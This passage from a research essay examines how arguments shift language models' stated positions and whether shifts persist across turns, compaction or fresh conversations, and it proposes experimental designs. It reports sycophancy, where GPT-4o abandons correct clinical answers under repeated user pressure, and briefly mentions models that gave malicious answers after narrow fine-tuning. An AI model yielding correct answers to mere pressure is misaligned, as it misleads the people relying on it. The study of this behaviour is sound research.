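net effect on day *t* = M·e^(−mt) − C·e^(−ct)

M and C are the initial strengths of the message and the cue, and *m* and *c* are their rates of decay. If both start at 20 points, the net effect is zero at first. Suppose the message's influence halves every 60 days and the cue's halves every 10. On day 10 the message contributes 17.8 points and the cue takes away 10, for a net effect of 7.8. The net effect is 11.6 points on day 30, then falls to 5.0 on day 120 because the message is fading too.

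Differential decay explains why order matters, since Pratkanis and his colleagues expected information that comes first to last longer than information that follows it. It is also compatible with Kumkale and Albarracín's finding that the length of the delay made no detectable difference. In the example, the net effect is 7.8 points on day 10 and 7.9 on day 80, so studies that measured on those two days could report nearly the same rise.

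The reminder experiment is consistent with both explanations. Reminding people of the source might have restored its broken link to the message, or it might have renewed the effect of a cue that had worn off. The memory data are also inconclusive. In the 11 data sets that recorded how many people remembered the cue, the rise in persuasion was larger where fewer did. In Gruder's second experiment, 6 per cent or fewer remembered it. But someone who fails to mention a cue when asked may still recognise it when prompted, so poor recall does not show that the memory is gone.

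### Warning labels and the timing of source information

Fact-checking labels on social media are everyday discounting cues. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, had 541 Americans rate the accuracy of 15 news headlines, three of which the researchers had invented. Participants saw a warning before each invented headline, directly beneath it, or after they had rated it. Two weeks later, 418 of them saw the headlines again in a second survey, without warnings. All three types of warning had lost much of their effect, and people again believed headlines they had once known to be false, especially those that suited their politics. Warnings shown before the headline worked slightly better than the others but did not prevent this.

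This looks like a sleeper effect, but the study had no group that never saw a warning, so it cannot show how belief would have changed without one. Repetition may also be the cause, because people tend to find a statement more believable when they have encountered it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. One explanation of this effect, described in *The Trajectory of Truth*, also relies on dissociation, in which people remember a statement's content but forget where they saw it. If that explanation is right, the effect of repetition should grow with time, whereas under other explanations it should shrink.

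Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested whether it matters when people learn how credible a source is. Their 435 participants read a fictitious news report in which a company was blamed for an incident and the accusation was later retracted. Each statement came from either a credible journalist or a blogger with low credibility. When participants learned how credible the source was just before each statement, a credible accuser made the accusation harder to undo and a credible retractor made it easier. Credibility made no difference when they learned about it only after the statement.

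This seems to conflict with the sleeper studies, which mostly found a rise when the cue came last, because a late cue that has no influence leaves nothing to wear off. The type of cue may explain the difference. Gruder's participants read that the conclusion was false, which is a much stronger objection than learning that the writer is a blogger. In the meta-analysis, such disclaimers produced a rise of 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 for untrustworthy sources.

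### What could produce the effect in a model

A discounting cue stays available to a model while it remains in context, but the message could still become more persuasive later in two ways. First, the cue might lose influence faster than the message as filler turns accumulate, even though both remain in context verbatim. This would be the counterpart of differential decay, measured in tokens instead of days. Second, software could remove the cue and leave the message. An application that drops its oldest turns might do this if the cue came first, and compaction could do it wherever the cue stood, if the summary kept the arguments but left out who made them. The cue's effect would then reset while the message's effect persisted. Agents that save notes for later sessions might lose source information in a similar way.

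A sleeper effect also requires a cue that influences the model at first, and models differ greatly in how much a source's record affects their judgment. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models invented scenarios in which two sources disagreed about a fact. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, asked it to choose between the two claims. They then swapped the records and measured how far the choices moved.

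Most of the leading models identified the better source almost perfectly, but they differed widely in how much the source affected their choices. Swapping the records changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33 and GPT-5.4's by 6. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5 per cent of the time, but its choices did not change. A model may therefore correctly call a source unreliable and still answer the question without taking that into account. If this carries over to arguments about values, a model like Qwen3.8-27B could not show a sleeper effect with this sort of cue, because the cue would not have reduced the message's influence in the first place.

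Zhang and colleagues also tested something like Kelman and Hovland's reminder by adding a passage to the request that restated the facts about the sources, including their records. The effect of swapping the records rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points in one Qwen model and from 4.6 to 13.6 in another, but barely changed in a smaller Qwen model. When they organised the same facts and added a rule for weighing evidence, the effect rose to about 65 points in the two larger models.

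The parallel with the reminder is limited. The restated facts included more than the sources' records, and they came in the same request as the original ones, with no filler turns in between. The experiment shows that repeating source information can increase its influence, but not that the influence had declined beforehand. It also concerned factual disputes rather than moral or political positions.

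### A four-group test

A researcher could test for a sleeper effect in a model's stated values by running four kinds of conversation and probing each one twice, once immediately and once after twenty unrelated turns. The ratings below are invented. They continue the example of the claim that it is wrong to keep animals in zoos, which had a baseline rating of 30.

| Group | Text about zoos before the probe | Immediate rating | Later rating |
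|---|---|---|---|
| No message | None | 30 | 30 |
| Message alone | The argument | 60 | 52 |
| Message and cue | The argument, then a note that its author invented the evidence | 34 | 44 |
| Message, cue and reminder | The same, with the note repeated just before the later probe | 34 | 33 |

These numbers would show an absolute sleeper effect. The message-and-cue group starts slightly above the baseline, so there is no boomerang effect, and it gains 10 points while the no-message group gains none. Compared with the message-alone group, the cue lowers the rating by 26 points at first (60 − 34) but by only 8 later (52 − 44), so its effect shrinks by 69 per cent. The message's own effect shrinks by 27 per cent, from 30 points to 22. The reminder brings the rating back down to 33, so the cue can still work when the model is shown it again.

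All four groups should receive the same filler turns, and the model's replies should be controlled too. If the model answers the note by rejecting the argument, that reply stays in the context and may influence the later rating. The researcher could avoid this by writing the same brief, neutral reply into every conversation. As before, the probes should go to copies of the conversation.

Half the conversations should put the cue before the message. Order matters in people, and it can affect models for reasons unrelated to trust. In Zhang and colleagues' main tests, changing the order of the reports moved one model's choices by 44 percentage points and another's by 39 in the opposite direction, while GPT-6 Sol's hardly moved. The researcher should also ask the model, in separate copies of the conversation, whether the message's author is reliable. If the model still recognises at the later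 probe that the author is unreliable, but its rating has risen, the cue has lost influence even though the model can still identify it.

Precise estimates are easier to get with a model than in most of the human studies. With 100 copies per group at each probe and a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 10-point gain relative to the no-message group would extend about 6 points on either side. But this experiment uses only one argument and one note, so a general conclusion would require testing many arguments on many topics.

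To test the effect of removing a cue, the researcher would run the same groups, have the software summarise the older turns before the later probe, and read the summaries. If a summary kept the argument but omitted the note, the message-and-cue group's rating should jump towards the message-alone group's at that point. If the cue were instead losing influence, the rating would more likely rise gradually across the filler turns, which extra probes along the way could detect.

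## Why a shifted position disappears in a fresh context

When software drops a discounting cue from a conversation, the cue stops influencing the model's answers. Opening a new conversation does the same to the whole argument. In the zoo example, the model's average rating rose from 30 to 65 under argument and was 30 again in a fresh context. Those numbers were invented, but the argument for expecting a real model to behave this way has three premises:

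1. The weights do not change during a conversation.
2. The distribution of a model's replies depends only on its weights, the text it receives and the sampling settings, which control how the software picks each token.
3. A fresh context does not contain the persuading text.

If all three are true, the model in the new conversation has the same weights as before the argument and receives the question without the argument in its context. Its answers should therefore return to the baseline distribution.

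The third premise covers only one missing piece of text. For the baseline to return, the rest of the context and the sampling settings must also match those used when the researcher measured the baseline.

### Where the argument can fail

Arguing with a chatbot does not alter its weights, but the company can replace the model between two conversations without announcing it. The new model has its own baseline. If it rates the zoo claim at 45, a user who argued for the claim the day before could easily think the argument changed the rating. The argument had no effect on the new rating unless the company trained the new model on that conversation.

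Some products also switch between models within a conversation. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) points out that some versions of GPT-5 send each message to one of several internal models, depending on features of the prompt. A bare question about zoos and the same question after ten rounds of argument might go to different models. Part of the measured shift would then be a difference between the two models, and that part would disappear in a new conversation because the bare question would go to the first model again.

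The premise that a model's replies depend only on its weights and the text is nearly true, but sampling settings also affect them. The main one is the temperature, which controls how often the software picks something other than the most probable token. Suppose a model chooses between positions A and B with a single token and picks B 30 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it would pick B about 16 per cent of the time, and at 0 it would always pick A. An application that changed its temperature between two conversations would change the distribution of replies even if the weights and the text stayed the same.

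At a temperature of 0, identical requests should produce identical replies, but often they don't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order of addition, so a reply can depend on how busy the server was. No text leaks from one user's request into another's, and the load on a server is unrelated to what somebody argued in an earlier chat, so this effect makes answers vary a little more without moving them towards the persuaded position.

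A fresh context by definition contains none of the earlier conversation, but a new chat in an application may include a hidden system prompt or notes from a memory feature. If the company adds an instruction overnight to stay neutral on contested moral questions, the zoo rating might go from 30 to 50 for every user. A stored note about yesterday's argument is a more direct exception, since it can bring part of the persuasion into today's chat.

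A researcher can test whether an earlier argument changed a model's answers by using accounts that never had the argument as a control group. If the control accounts' answers have also changed, the cause is probably a new model, system prompt or setting. If only the accounts that had the argument give different answers, something from it has carried over.

### What returns is a distribution

Even after a complete reset, a user may not get the original answer in a new conversation. Suppose a model must say whether zoos are acceptable (A) or wrong (B). It picks B 30 per cent of the time in a fresh context and 70 per cent of the time after a persuasive argument. If 1,000 users make the argument, open a new conversation and ask once, about 300 will get B even though nothing carried over, and some of them will conclude that the model remembered them.

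A single B is weak evidence, because it is only 2.3 times as likely if the whole shift carried over as if none of it did. Five answers of B in five new conversations would be much stronger evidence, since a complete reset would produce that only about 0.2 per cent of the time. But carry-over might be partial, and small differences take many more runs to detect. A researcher needs two groups of new conversations, one following the argument and one with no argument beforehand. The number of runs needed in each group is approximately

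n = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

where p1 is the share of B answers without the argument and p2 the share after it. The constant 7.84 gives the test a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If carry-over raises the share from 30 to 40 per cent, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 353 runs per group.

| Share of B after the argument, in new conversations | Carry-over | Runs needed per group |
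|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40 points | about 20 |
| 50% | 20 points | about 90 |
| 40% | 10 points | about 350 |
| 35% | 5 points | about 1,370 |

If thousands of earlier runs have already established the baseline, a study needs new runs only for the group that follows the argument, and about 170 are enough to detect a 10-point difference.

Finding no difference does not prove a complete reset. If each group has 100 runs and both choose B 30 times, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends about 13 percentage points either side of zero. Each run must also be a separate conversation. In an application with memory, the test conversations may also leave notes that affect later runs.

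### How much answers vary between fresh contexts

Models are fairly consistent when they judge the same everyday dilemma repeatedly. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged each dilemma three times at a temperature of 0.4. Depending on the model, the three verdicts were not all the same for 4 to 13 per cent of the dilemmas.

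When three verdicts split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree. Someone who asked only twice would therefore see the verdict change on roughly 3 to 9 per cent of dilemmas, even without any persuasion.

The unstable verdicts were mostly on morally ambiguous dilemmas. Rewriting the story, for instance by adding that friends had taken the narrator's side, was also most likely to change the verdict on these dilemmas. If sustained argument works in a similar way, a carry-over test will need the most runs on the questions where models' positions are easiest to shift.

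Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, tested stability over a longer period. Eight models, run at a temperature of 0, chose between pairs of values, such as security and self-direction, in invented dilemmas. Lee reports repeating some of the questions three to four weeks later, when 91.7 to 98.6 per cent of the choices matched, depending on the model. Other people presumably argued with those models in the meantime, so this is the result we would expect if users' arguments do not change the weights.

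Lee's study is a working paper from the organisation that employs its author. The stated three-week interval is doubtful for two of the models, because the paper is dated April 2026 and records first access to them on 9 and 10 April, barely three weeks before the month ended.

Answers on rating scales tend to vary more than answers to two-option questions, partly because the scales have five or seven options. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations questions about healthcare decisions, ten times in each condition. The most common rating accounted for a median of 63 to 84 per cent of the answers, depending on the question.

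The most unstable answers came from a task that has little to do with values. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted which emoji belonged with a tweet, answering each query five times at a temperature of 0.2. More than half of the queries produced inconsistent answers. But a model that gave its most common answer 87 per cent of the time would fail to give five identical answers on about half of the queries, because 0.87 to the fifth power is about 0.5. The share of queries counted as inconsistent grows with the number of runs, so studies that used three, five and ten runs are hard to compare directly.

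Rewording a question changes the answer more often than repeating it does. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the dilemmas from a different point of view, 24.3 per cent of the verdicts changed. Lee had each model write five stories around the same conflict of values, and all five choices matched in only 57.4 to 69.2 per cent of cases. A user who phrases the question slightly differently in a new chat may get a different answer because of the wording alone.

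### Asking again after persuasion

None of these studies involved persuading a model and then asking it the same question again in a new session. Such direct tests are hard to find, and most researchers who study persuading models seem to assume that a new session resets the model's position.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how far models' stated positions shifted after debating, being persuaded, reading or doing research. They asked each question with an empty context, let the model do the task, and then asked again with the accumulated text still in place. After debates on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position had shifted in 54.7 per cent of cases. They did not ask again in a new conversation. Jeong and colleagues asked again later, but in the same conversation, so the persuading text was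 still present.

Experiments like these assume the reset but don't test it. Geng and colleagues ran each pair of models through 30 safety queries and 30 moral dilemmas three times. If one conversation could influence the next, the "before" answers in later runs would already reflect earlier runs. The assumption is reasonable when researchers use a stateless interface. It is much less safe in a consumer application, so a direct test would be most useful there.

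Variation between fresh contexts could also explain small shifts. GPT-5's stated position shifted in 1.7 per cent of cases after it had researched political topics. If political questions are about as unstable as the Reddit dilemmas, asking twice with no research in between could produce that much change. A shift of 54.7 per cent is far too large to explain this way.

### Reopening and copying a conversation

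In the earlier zoo example, if the user saved the conversation when the rating was 65, the model should still give 65 when the user reopens it, whether a minute or a year later, provided that the company runs the same model with the same settings. Every new conversation during that year would have started at 30.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe what happens inside the model when a conversation resumes after a year. As a model processes a conversation, it computes a set of numbers for each token and uses them in the calculations for later tokens. Software caches these numbers to avoid computing them again. If the cache is gone, the software runs the transcript through the same model again, which rebuilds the same numbers apart from tiny rounding differences. Only the text therefore has to be saved during the year.

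A different model would compute different numbers from the same transcript. Beckmann and Butlin illustrate this with an earlier experiment in which Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line and steered the line towards that ending. If another model took over after the first two words, it would receive those words but not the representation, and it might end the line with "habit". Likewise, if the company has retired the old model, its replacement would receive the whole argument about zoos, including the old model's concessions, and might rate the claim at 40 or 80.

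Copying a conversation shows even more clearly that the shift is separate from the model. Suppose a user has been chatting with a model about pets, and the zoo rating is still 30. The user copies the conversation and argues about zoos in one copy until the rating reaches 65. In the other copy, the rating is still 30. Both ratings come from the same weights, and the user can switch between them at any time.

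### What the argument changed

Since the same weights produce both ratings, it is unclear what the argument changed. Philosophers disagree about which part of a language model, if any, has beliefs and values, and their answers lead to three accounts of the shift.

One account is that only the model's output changed. A model produces a likely continuation of the text it receives, and an argument against zoos has a different likely continuation than a bare question does. Congdon takes a similar view, describing a chatbot's apparent beliefs as predictions of what a helpful assistant would say in that context.

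The philosopher Jonathan Birch reaches a related conclusion in passages that Keeling and Street (2026) quote and dispute in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. Different data centres may process successive steps of the same conversation, and Birch argues that only the text connects them, so the impression that the same someone is present throughout is an illusion. If he is right, nobody in the conversation came to oppose zoos or later went back to accepting them.

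Beckmann and Butlin's work provides a good objection to the output-only account. They took a conversation in which a model, Qwen 3 32B, had come to present itself as a conscious entity, and edited some of the cached numbers for the model's own earlier replies without changing the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a "language model" every time. The conversation had evidently changed something between the text and the output that affected later answers. Beckmann and Butlin call the experiment preliminary, since it used one model and one conversation. A defender of the output-only account could also reply that the cached numbers are computed from the text, so they are only a step in producing the output.

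The second account is that the character sustained in that conversation changed. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to virtual entities bound to the memory of a particular conversation. He credits these entities with "quasi-beliefs", meaning only that their behaviour can be interpreted as if they had beliefs. In a passage that Congdon quotes, Chalmers describes a conversation as a thread, a series of running instances of a model, each receiving the conversational history of the one before.

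According to Keeling and Street, the character exists in the exchange between user and model, somewhat like the characters two players sustain in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. They argue that such a character has real beliefs if attributing beliefs to it predicts the conversation better than any lower-level description.

On this account the word "reset" is slightly misleading, because the character in the saved conversation still opposes zoos. The new conversation contains a different character that never heard the argument. If someone copies a conversation, each copy contains its own character, and the two share a past up to the point of copying.

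Congdon objects that a single instruction to play a villain will immediately invert a chatbot's quasi-beliefs, and he argues that "belief" is therefore a poor name for them. Chalmers concedes that quasi-beliefs require little, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them.

Roleplay may not completely replace a model's usual assistant character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that a model's roleplay personas keep a core of internal features associated with that character, while characters in stories do not. The paper leaves open whether these personas are altered versions of the assistant or separate speakers, so it is also uncertain how many characters a conversation contains.

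A researcher could test the character account by presenting the zoo argument, then asking about hunting, leather and animal testing as well as zoos, in separate copies of the conversation. If the ratings all move in the same direction, attributing a changed view of animals to a character would predict more than a list of separate answers would. If only the zoo rating moves, the output-only account explains the result just as well.

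The third account is that nothing changed. Training fixed how the model would respond to every possible context, so it was already true before the conversation that the model would average 30 with no argument and 65 after this one. The argument only revealed the second fact. Beckmann and Butlin reason similarly about models trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, that then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They argue that such training could hardly have created the malicious views on dinner guests and politics, so the weights must already have contained the means of producing them.

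The best objection to the third account is that it makes the model's values too broad to be useful. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects the idea that users talk to the model itself, partly because the same model behaves too differently across contexts for any coherent description to fit it. If a model's "view" of zoos includes its reply to every possible argument, it includes both opposing zoos and approving of them. The account would also seem to imply, wrongly, that people never change their minds, since anyone persuaded by a good argument was already the kind of person it would persuade.

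People and models differ when someone repeats the question later. Hearing an argument changes a person's brain, so voters in the Miami canvassing study answered differently three months later, with no canvasser present. Hearing an argument in a conversation doesn't change a model's weights. The third account is therefore correct for the model as a whole, but something shorter-lived may have changed inside the conversation.

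## Whether a shift holds after the persuasion stops

After the argument ends, the persuading text stays in the context for the rest of the conversation, but a new conversation starts without it. Many experiments on persuading models stop before the conversation moves on to anything else, so they can't show whether the changed answer lasts.

### How far positions move during an argument

Geng and colleagues measured the shift itself in two set-ups. In the first, two models took opposite sides and tried to convince each other over ten rounds. In the second, one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade another with a single technique, such as supplying relevant facts, appealing to that model's values or encouraging it to take someone else's perspective. Some of the questions were moral dilemmas that a model had written from principles in Michael Sandel's book *Justice*. The others were risky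 requests that one model in the pair would fulfil and the other would refuse.

The researchers also measured behaviour. They asked the model what it would do in a situation or gave it invented tools to choose from. A second model then judged which position the choice implied. A model that says it supports veganism, for instance, might not pick the vegan restaurant. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the answer or the action changed.

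| Model | Answer, after debate | Answer, after facts | Action, after debate | Action, after facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 40.6 | 43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 40.0 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 23.9 | 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 17.8 | 19.4 |

GPT-5's answers changed about twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4's, but the two models' actions changed about equally often. The ranking of the techniques also depends on the measure. Facts reversed more of GPT-5's answers than appeals to values did (72.7 against 60.8 per cent), but appeals to values moved its ratings further away from its original side, by an average of 35.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 29.4 for facts.

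For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the persuasion from two rounds to ten. Most of the change in stated positions came in the first few rounds, while the change in behaviour kept growing as the conversation went on. A study of persistence that measures only stated positions could therefore miss part of the change.

Geng and colleagues asked their final questions as soon as the task ended. They leave for future work how long the shifts last, whether they decay and how later conversation affects them.

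### A test with eight unrelated questions

Jeong and colleagues tested whether the changed answer survives a change of subject. Each run had four steps:

1. The model read two opposing claims, chose the one it agreed with more, and gave a one-sentence reason.
2. It received one sentence of at most 28 words in favour of the other claim. A separate model had written the sentence using one of five tactics: logic, the endorsement of an authority, evidence, urgency, or anchoring, which means making a large demand first so that a smaller one seems reasonable.
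3. In a "commitment" step, it said whether it agreed with the new position, restated that position in its own words, and named one consideration it would apply if the topic came up again.
4. It answered the original question a second time, then eight unrelated questions, then the original question a third time.

The claims came from a dataset Anthropic built to measure how persuasive its models are. Jeong and colleagues report using 56 pairs of claims, but the results for each version of the system prompt are all multiples of 1/28, so 56 is probably the number of single claims, with two per topic. The pooled results are consistent with 196 runs per condition.

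To find out how durable the changes were, runs in which the model never changed its answer have to come out of the calculation:

share that faded = faded / (persisted + faded)

For GPT-4.1-nano with an authority's endorsement, that is 20.9 / (69.4 + 20.9), or about 23 per cent.

| Model | Tactic | Persisted | Faded | Unchanged | Share of changes that faded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | None | 51.5 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 36% |
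| GPT-4.1-nano | Authority | 69.4 | 20.9 | 9.7 | 23% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | None | 32.7 | 5.6 | 61.7 | 15% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Authority | 43.9 | 6.6 | 49.5 | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 86.7 | 0.5 | 12.8 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Authority | 75.0 | 0.5 | 24.5 | 1% |

The other four tactics gave similar results. GPT-4.1-nano's changes faded in 25 to 27 per cent of cases after logic, urgency or anchoring, and in 23 per cent after evidence. For Mistral Nemo the range was 6 to 12 per cent, and Llama almost never returned to its original position. Most changes of position in these tests therefore lasted through a change of subject. But eight short questions add little text, and a shift that lasts through them might still shrink over dozens of turns.

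Jeong and colleagues also ran a small test on a moral judgment, using only GPT-4.1-nano. The model judged whether someone may skip the queue at a deli, either to refill a cup of tap water or to join a spouse who is already ordering. They then tried to persuade it of the opposite verdict. The model changed its verdict and kept the new one in 47 of 120 runs (39 per cent), compared with 491 of 750 runs (65 per cent) on the opinion topics. Moral verdicts might be harder to change, but the wording of the probe could also explain the difference, because it reminded the model each time it answered that exceptions for convenience are usually impermissible.

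### What happened without persuasion

Even with no persuasive tactic, GPT-4.1-nano changed its answer in 80 per cent of runs and Llama in 87 per cent. Most of those changes count as persisting.

Random variation can't explain these results, so something in the conversation was influencing the answers. If a model drew each answer independently and picked claim B with probability *p*, its second answer would differ from its first with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50 per cent. Changes would also fade exactly as often as they persisted, since both outcomes would have probability *p*(1 − *p*). In the experiment, two of the three models changed their answers more than half the time, and in all three, changes persisted far more often than they faded.

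The commitment step may explain why most answers reversed without persuasion. Jeong and colleagues describe two kinds of run without persuasion, one with only the probes and one that adds a neutral message and the commitment step. Their table labels the row only as having no tactic, so it is unclear which kind it reports. If those runs included the commitment step, the model had to restate the opposite position in its own words and think of a consideration to apply, which is mild persuasion even without an argument. If the runs had only the probes, asking the same question again was enough to reverse most answers. A small model might treat the repeated question as a hint that its first answer was wrong.

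In either case, the tactic's effect is the difference between the runs with it and the runs without it, as in Coppock's experiments on people. With an authority's endorsement, the share of runs in which GPT-4.1-nano held the new position was 10 percentage points higher than in the no-tactic group at the second probe and 18 points higher at the third, a persistence ratio of about 1.75. The gap widened because support fell less over the eight questions with the endorsement (from 90 to 69 per cent of runs) than without it (from 80 to 52 per cent). The endorsement seems to have helped the model keep the new position more than it helped persuade the model to adopt it.

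The same calculation gives Mistral Nemo a ratio of about 0.9, as its difference fell from 12 points to 11. Llama showed the opposite effect, holding the new position 12 points less often at both probes when it had received the endorsement. These estimates are rough. For GPT-4.1-nano, the 95 per cent confidence intervals extend about 7 points either side of the first difference and 10 either side of the second. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs reuse the same topics.

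The calculation also assumes that no model changed its answer only at the last probe. In a forced choice, a sleeper effect would produce that sequence, A then A then B. Jeong and colleagues' three outcomes don't include it, yet they add up to 100 per cent, so either it never happened or those runs were counted in one of the three categories.

The system prompt also mattered. Each run began with a sentence describing a style, such as "neutral, concise, and practical" or "straightforward, efficient". With no tactic, Mistral Nemo's changed answers persisted in 14 per cent of runs under the first description and 46 per cent under the second. This difference is larger than the effect of any tactic on the model's pooled results, although each figure comes from only 28 runs.

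### Earlier answers left in the conversation

By the third probe, the model has already argued for the new position in the commitment step and chosen it again, with a reason, at the second probe. Jeong and colleagues kept each run in a single conversation and do not say that they removed the earlier answers. If those answers were still there, the model could have copied its second answer at the third probe even if the persuasive sentence no longer had any influence.

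Copying would produce results like Llama's, where a changed answer almost never changed back under any condition. It fits GPT-4.1-nano less well, since that model returned to its first answer in about a quarter of the persuaded runs in which it had changed. But copying may be only one of several influences, and it could raise persistence in all three models without bringing any of them to 100 per cent.

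There is some evidence from medicine that models hold on to answers presented as their own. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions about patients. For 92 questions it had answered wrongly, the researchers asked it to choose between its own answer and a physician's correct one, each labelled with its source. It chose the answer labelled as the AI's 71 per cent of the time when that answer came first and 69 per cent when it came second, so the order of the options does not explain the preference.

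The label seems to explain only a little of this. When the researchers removed the labels, GPT-4o chose the correct answer in 35 per cent of cases, up from 29 to 32 per cent with them, a difference of three to five questions out of 92. When a physician instead challenged the model's answer directly, it switched to the correct one in only 20 per cent of cases. GPT-4o may have chosen the wrong answers mainly because it still judged them correct, and to a smaller extent because they were its own.

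Geng and colleagues' design avoids part of this problem because the first answer is not in the conversation and so cannot influence the last one. Their models still spent ten rounds stating and defending positions, but in a debate those statements are part of what the researchers are testing, so there is no reason to remove them.

### Probing a copy of the conversation

Sending each probe to a disposable copy of the conversation would remove this problem. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, the first probe would go to a fresh context, the second to copies made after the persuasion, and the third to copies made after the eight unrelated questions.

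Running the experiment both ways would show how much the probes matter. In an invented example, the model chooses claim B in 10 per cent of fresh contexts.

| Where the probes go | B after the persuasion | B after eight questions | Part of the shift that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 80% | 45% | 35 of 70 points |
| The conversation itself | 80% | 72% | 62 of 70 points |

In this example the persuasion lost half its effect, but the model's recorded answer hid most of the loss. Leaving the answers in accounts for the 27-point gap between 45 and 72 per cent. For simplicity, the example gives both versions the same result at the second probe. In a real experiment those results could differ too, because a first answer left in the conversation might pull the model back towards its original position. Contamination can therefore make a shift look smaller at first and more durable later.

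Percentages from many copies also show partial decay directly, whereas labelling each run as persisted or faded turns it into a clean split.

The commitment step, in which the model restates its concession, needs its own comparison because it is part of the persuasion and stays in the conversation however the researcher probes. A test could run the persuasive sentence with and without the commitment step, and the commitment step with and without the sentence. The first comparison matters for ordinary chats, where a user may or may not get the model to restate its concession.

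Each copy requires processing the whole conversation up to that point, so a hundred copies of a long session take a lot of compute. The method works best when there is only text to copy. If an agent has edited files, sent messages or logged in to a website, the researcher would also have to duplicate those changes outside its context.

### Whether the new position affects later work

Jeong and colleagues were mainly interested in agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. After persuading a model to change its position on a topic such as university tenure, they asked it to write a Python function or research an unrelated topic on the web. They then compared runs in which the new position had lasted with runs in which it had not.

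On coding, the two groups took about the same time and made a similar number of revisions. On web research, they differed little in how much they searched or how widely. None of the pooled differences was statistically significant for any of the three models. The researchers caution that the groups were defined by how the model responded to the persuasion, not by random assignment, so even a clear difference would not have shown that the new position caused it.

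Comparing whole conditions is more informative. GPT-4.1-nano visited an average of 4.6 web pages when it went straight to the task, 4.2 after a neutral exchange and 5.2 after a persuasive one. Within the persuasive condition, it visited 5.3 pages when the change of position had lasted and 5.2 when it hadn't. This suggests that the persuasive exchange had a small effect on browsing, and that it mattered very little whether the change of position lasted.

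The effect was stronger when the researchers skipped the persuasion and wrote the position into the task. In one version, they told the agent that it believed a claim and should act consistently with that belief. These agents ran an average of 3.2 searches, compared with 4.3 for agents told to stay neutral and 4.4 for agents told that they did not believe the claim. They also visited about 17 per cent fewer pages than the neutral group.

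Jeong and colleagues take the contrast to mean that a position affects behaviour more when it is stated explicitly at the start of the task than when the model has to infer it from earlier turns. That is plausible, but the instruction also told the model to let the belief influence how it framed issues and weighed trade-offs, which an ordinary user's argument would not do. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a reminder can do than of how long persuasion lasts.

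### Sycophantic answers under repeated pressure

Models often give up a correct answer when a user disagrees, even if the user offers no reason. Researchers call this tendency to go along with users sycophancy. A change the model made only to agree might be less likely to last than one it made because of an argument. Zhu and colleagues' medical experiments are relevant to this question.

In one experiment, GPT-4o first answered 216 questions correctly. The user then repeated the same objection in each of the next ten rounds. In four versions, the user said "I believe you are wrong" after a short introduction, such as that they disagreed, that they were a physician or that other physicians supported them. In a fifth version, the user named a particular wrong answer, and the researchers tried all four wrong options for each question.

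| What the user claimed | Trials in which the answer changed | Trials still wrong after round ten | Share of changed trials still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 22.7% | 13.4% | 59% |
| To be a physician | 9.7% | 6.9% | 71% |
| To be a senior physician | 8.3% | 6.0% | 72% |
| Support from other physicians | 15.7% | 13.9% | 88% |
| That a named wrong answer was correct | 16.0% | 15.9% | 99% |

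The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy Zhu and colleagues report for round ten. Plain disagreement changed the most answers, but about four in ten of the affected trials ended on the correct answer again. Naming a specific wrong answer changed fewer answers, but almost none of those trials returned to the correct one.

Zhu and colleagues also report a "persistence ratio" of 1.16 for plain disagreement and 5.79 for a named answer. They don't define it, but the figures fit the average number of rounds spent away from the original answer divided by the average number of times the answer changed. If that is the definition, each change under plain disagreement lasted little more than one round on average, because the model kept switching back and forth. The persistence ratio differs from the ratio of delayed to immediate effect.

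Part of the contrast arises because the user repeats the same message for ten rounds, even after the model changes its answer. A user who repeats "I believe you are wrong" is then objecting to the new answer as well, which gives the model a reason to move again, whereas a user who keeps naming option B is agreeing with the model once it has chosen B. The model would therefore tend to stay with B even if naming it were no more convincing than plain disagreement.

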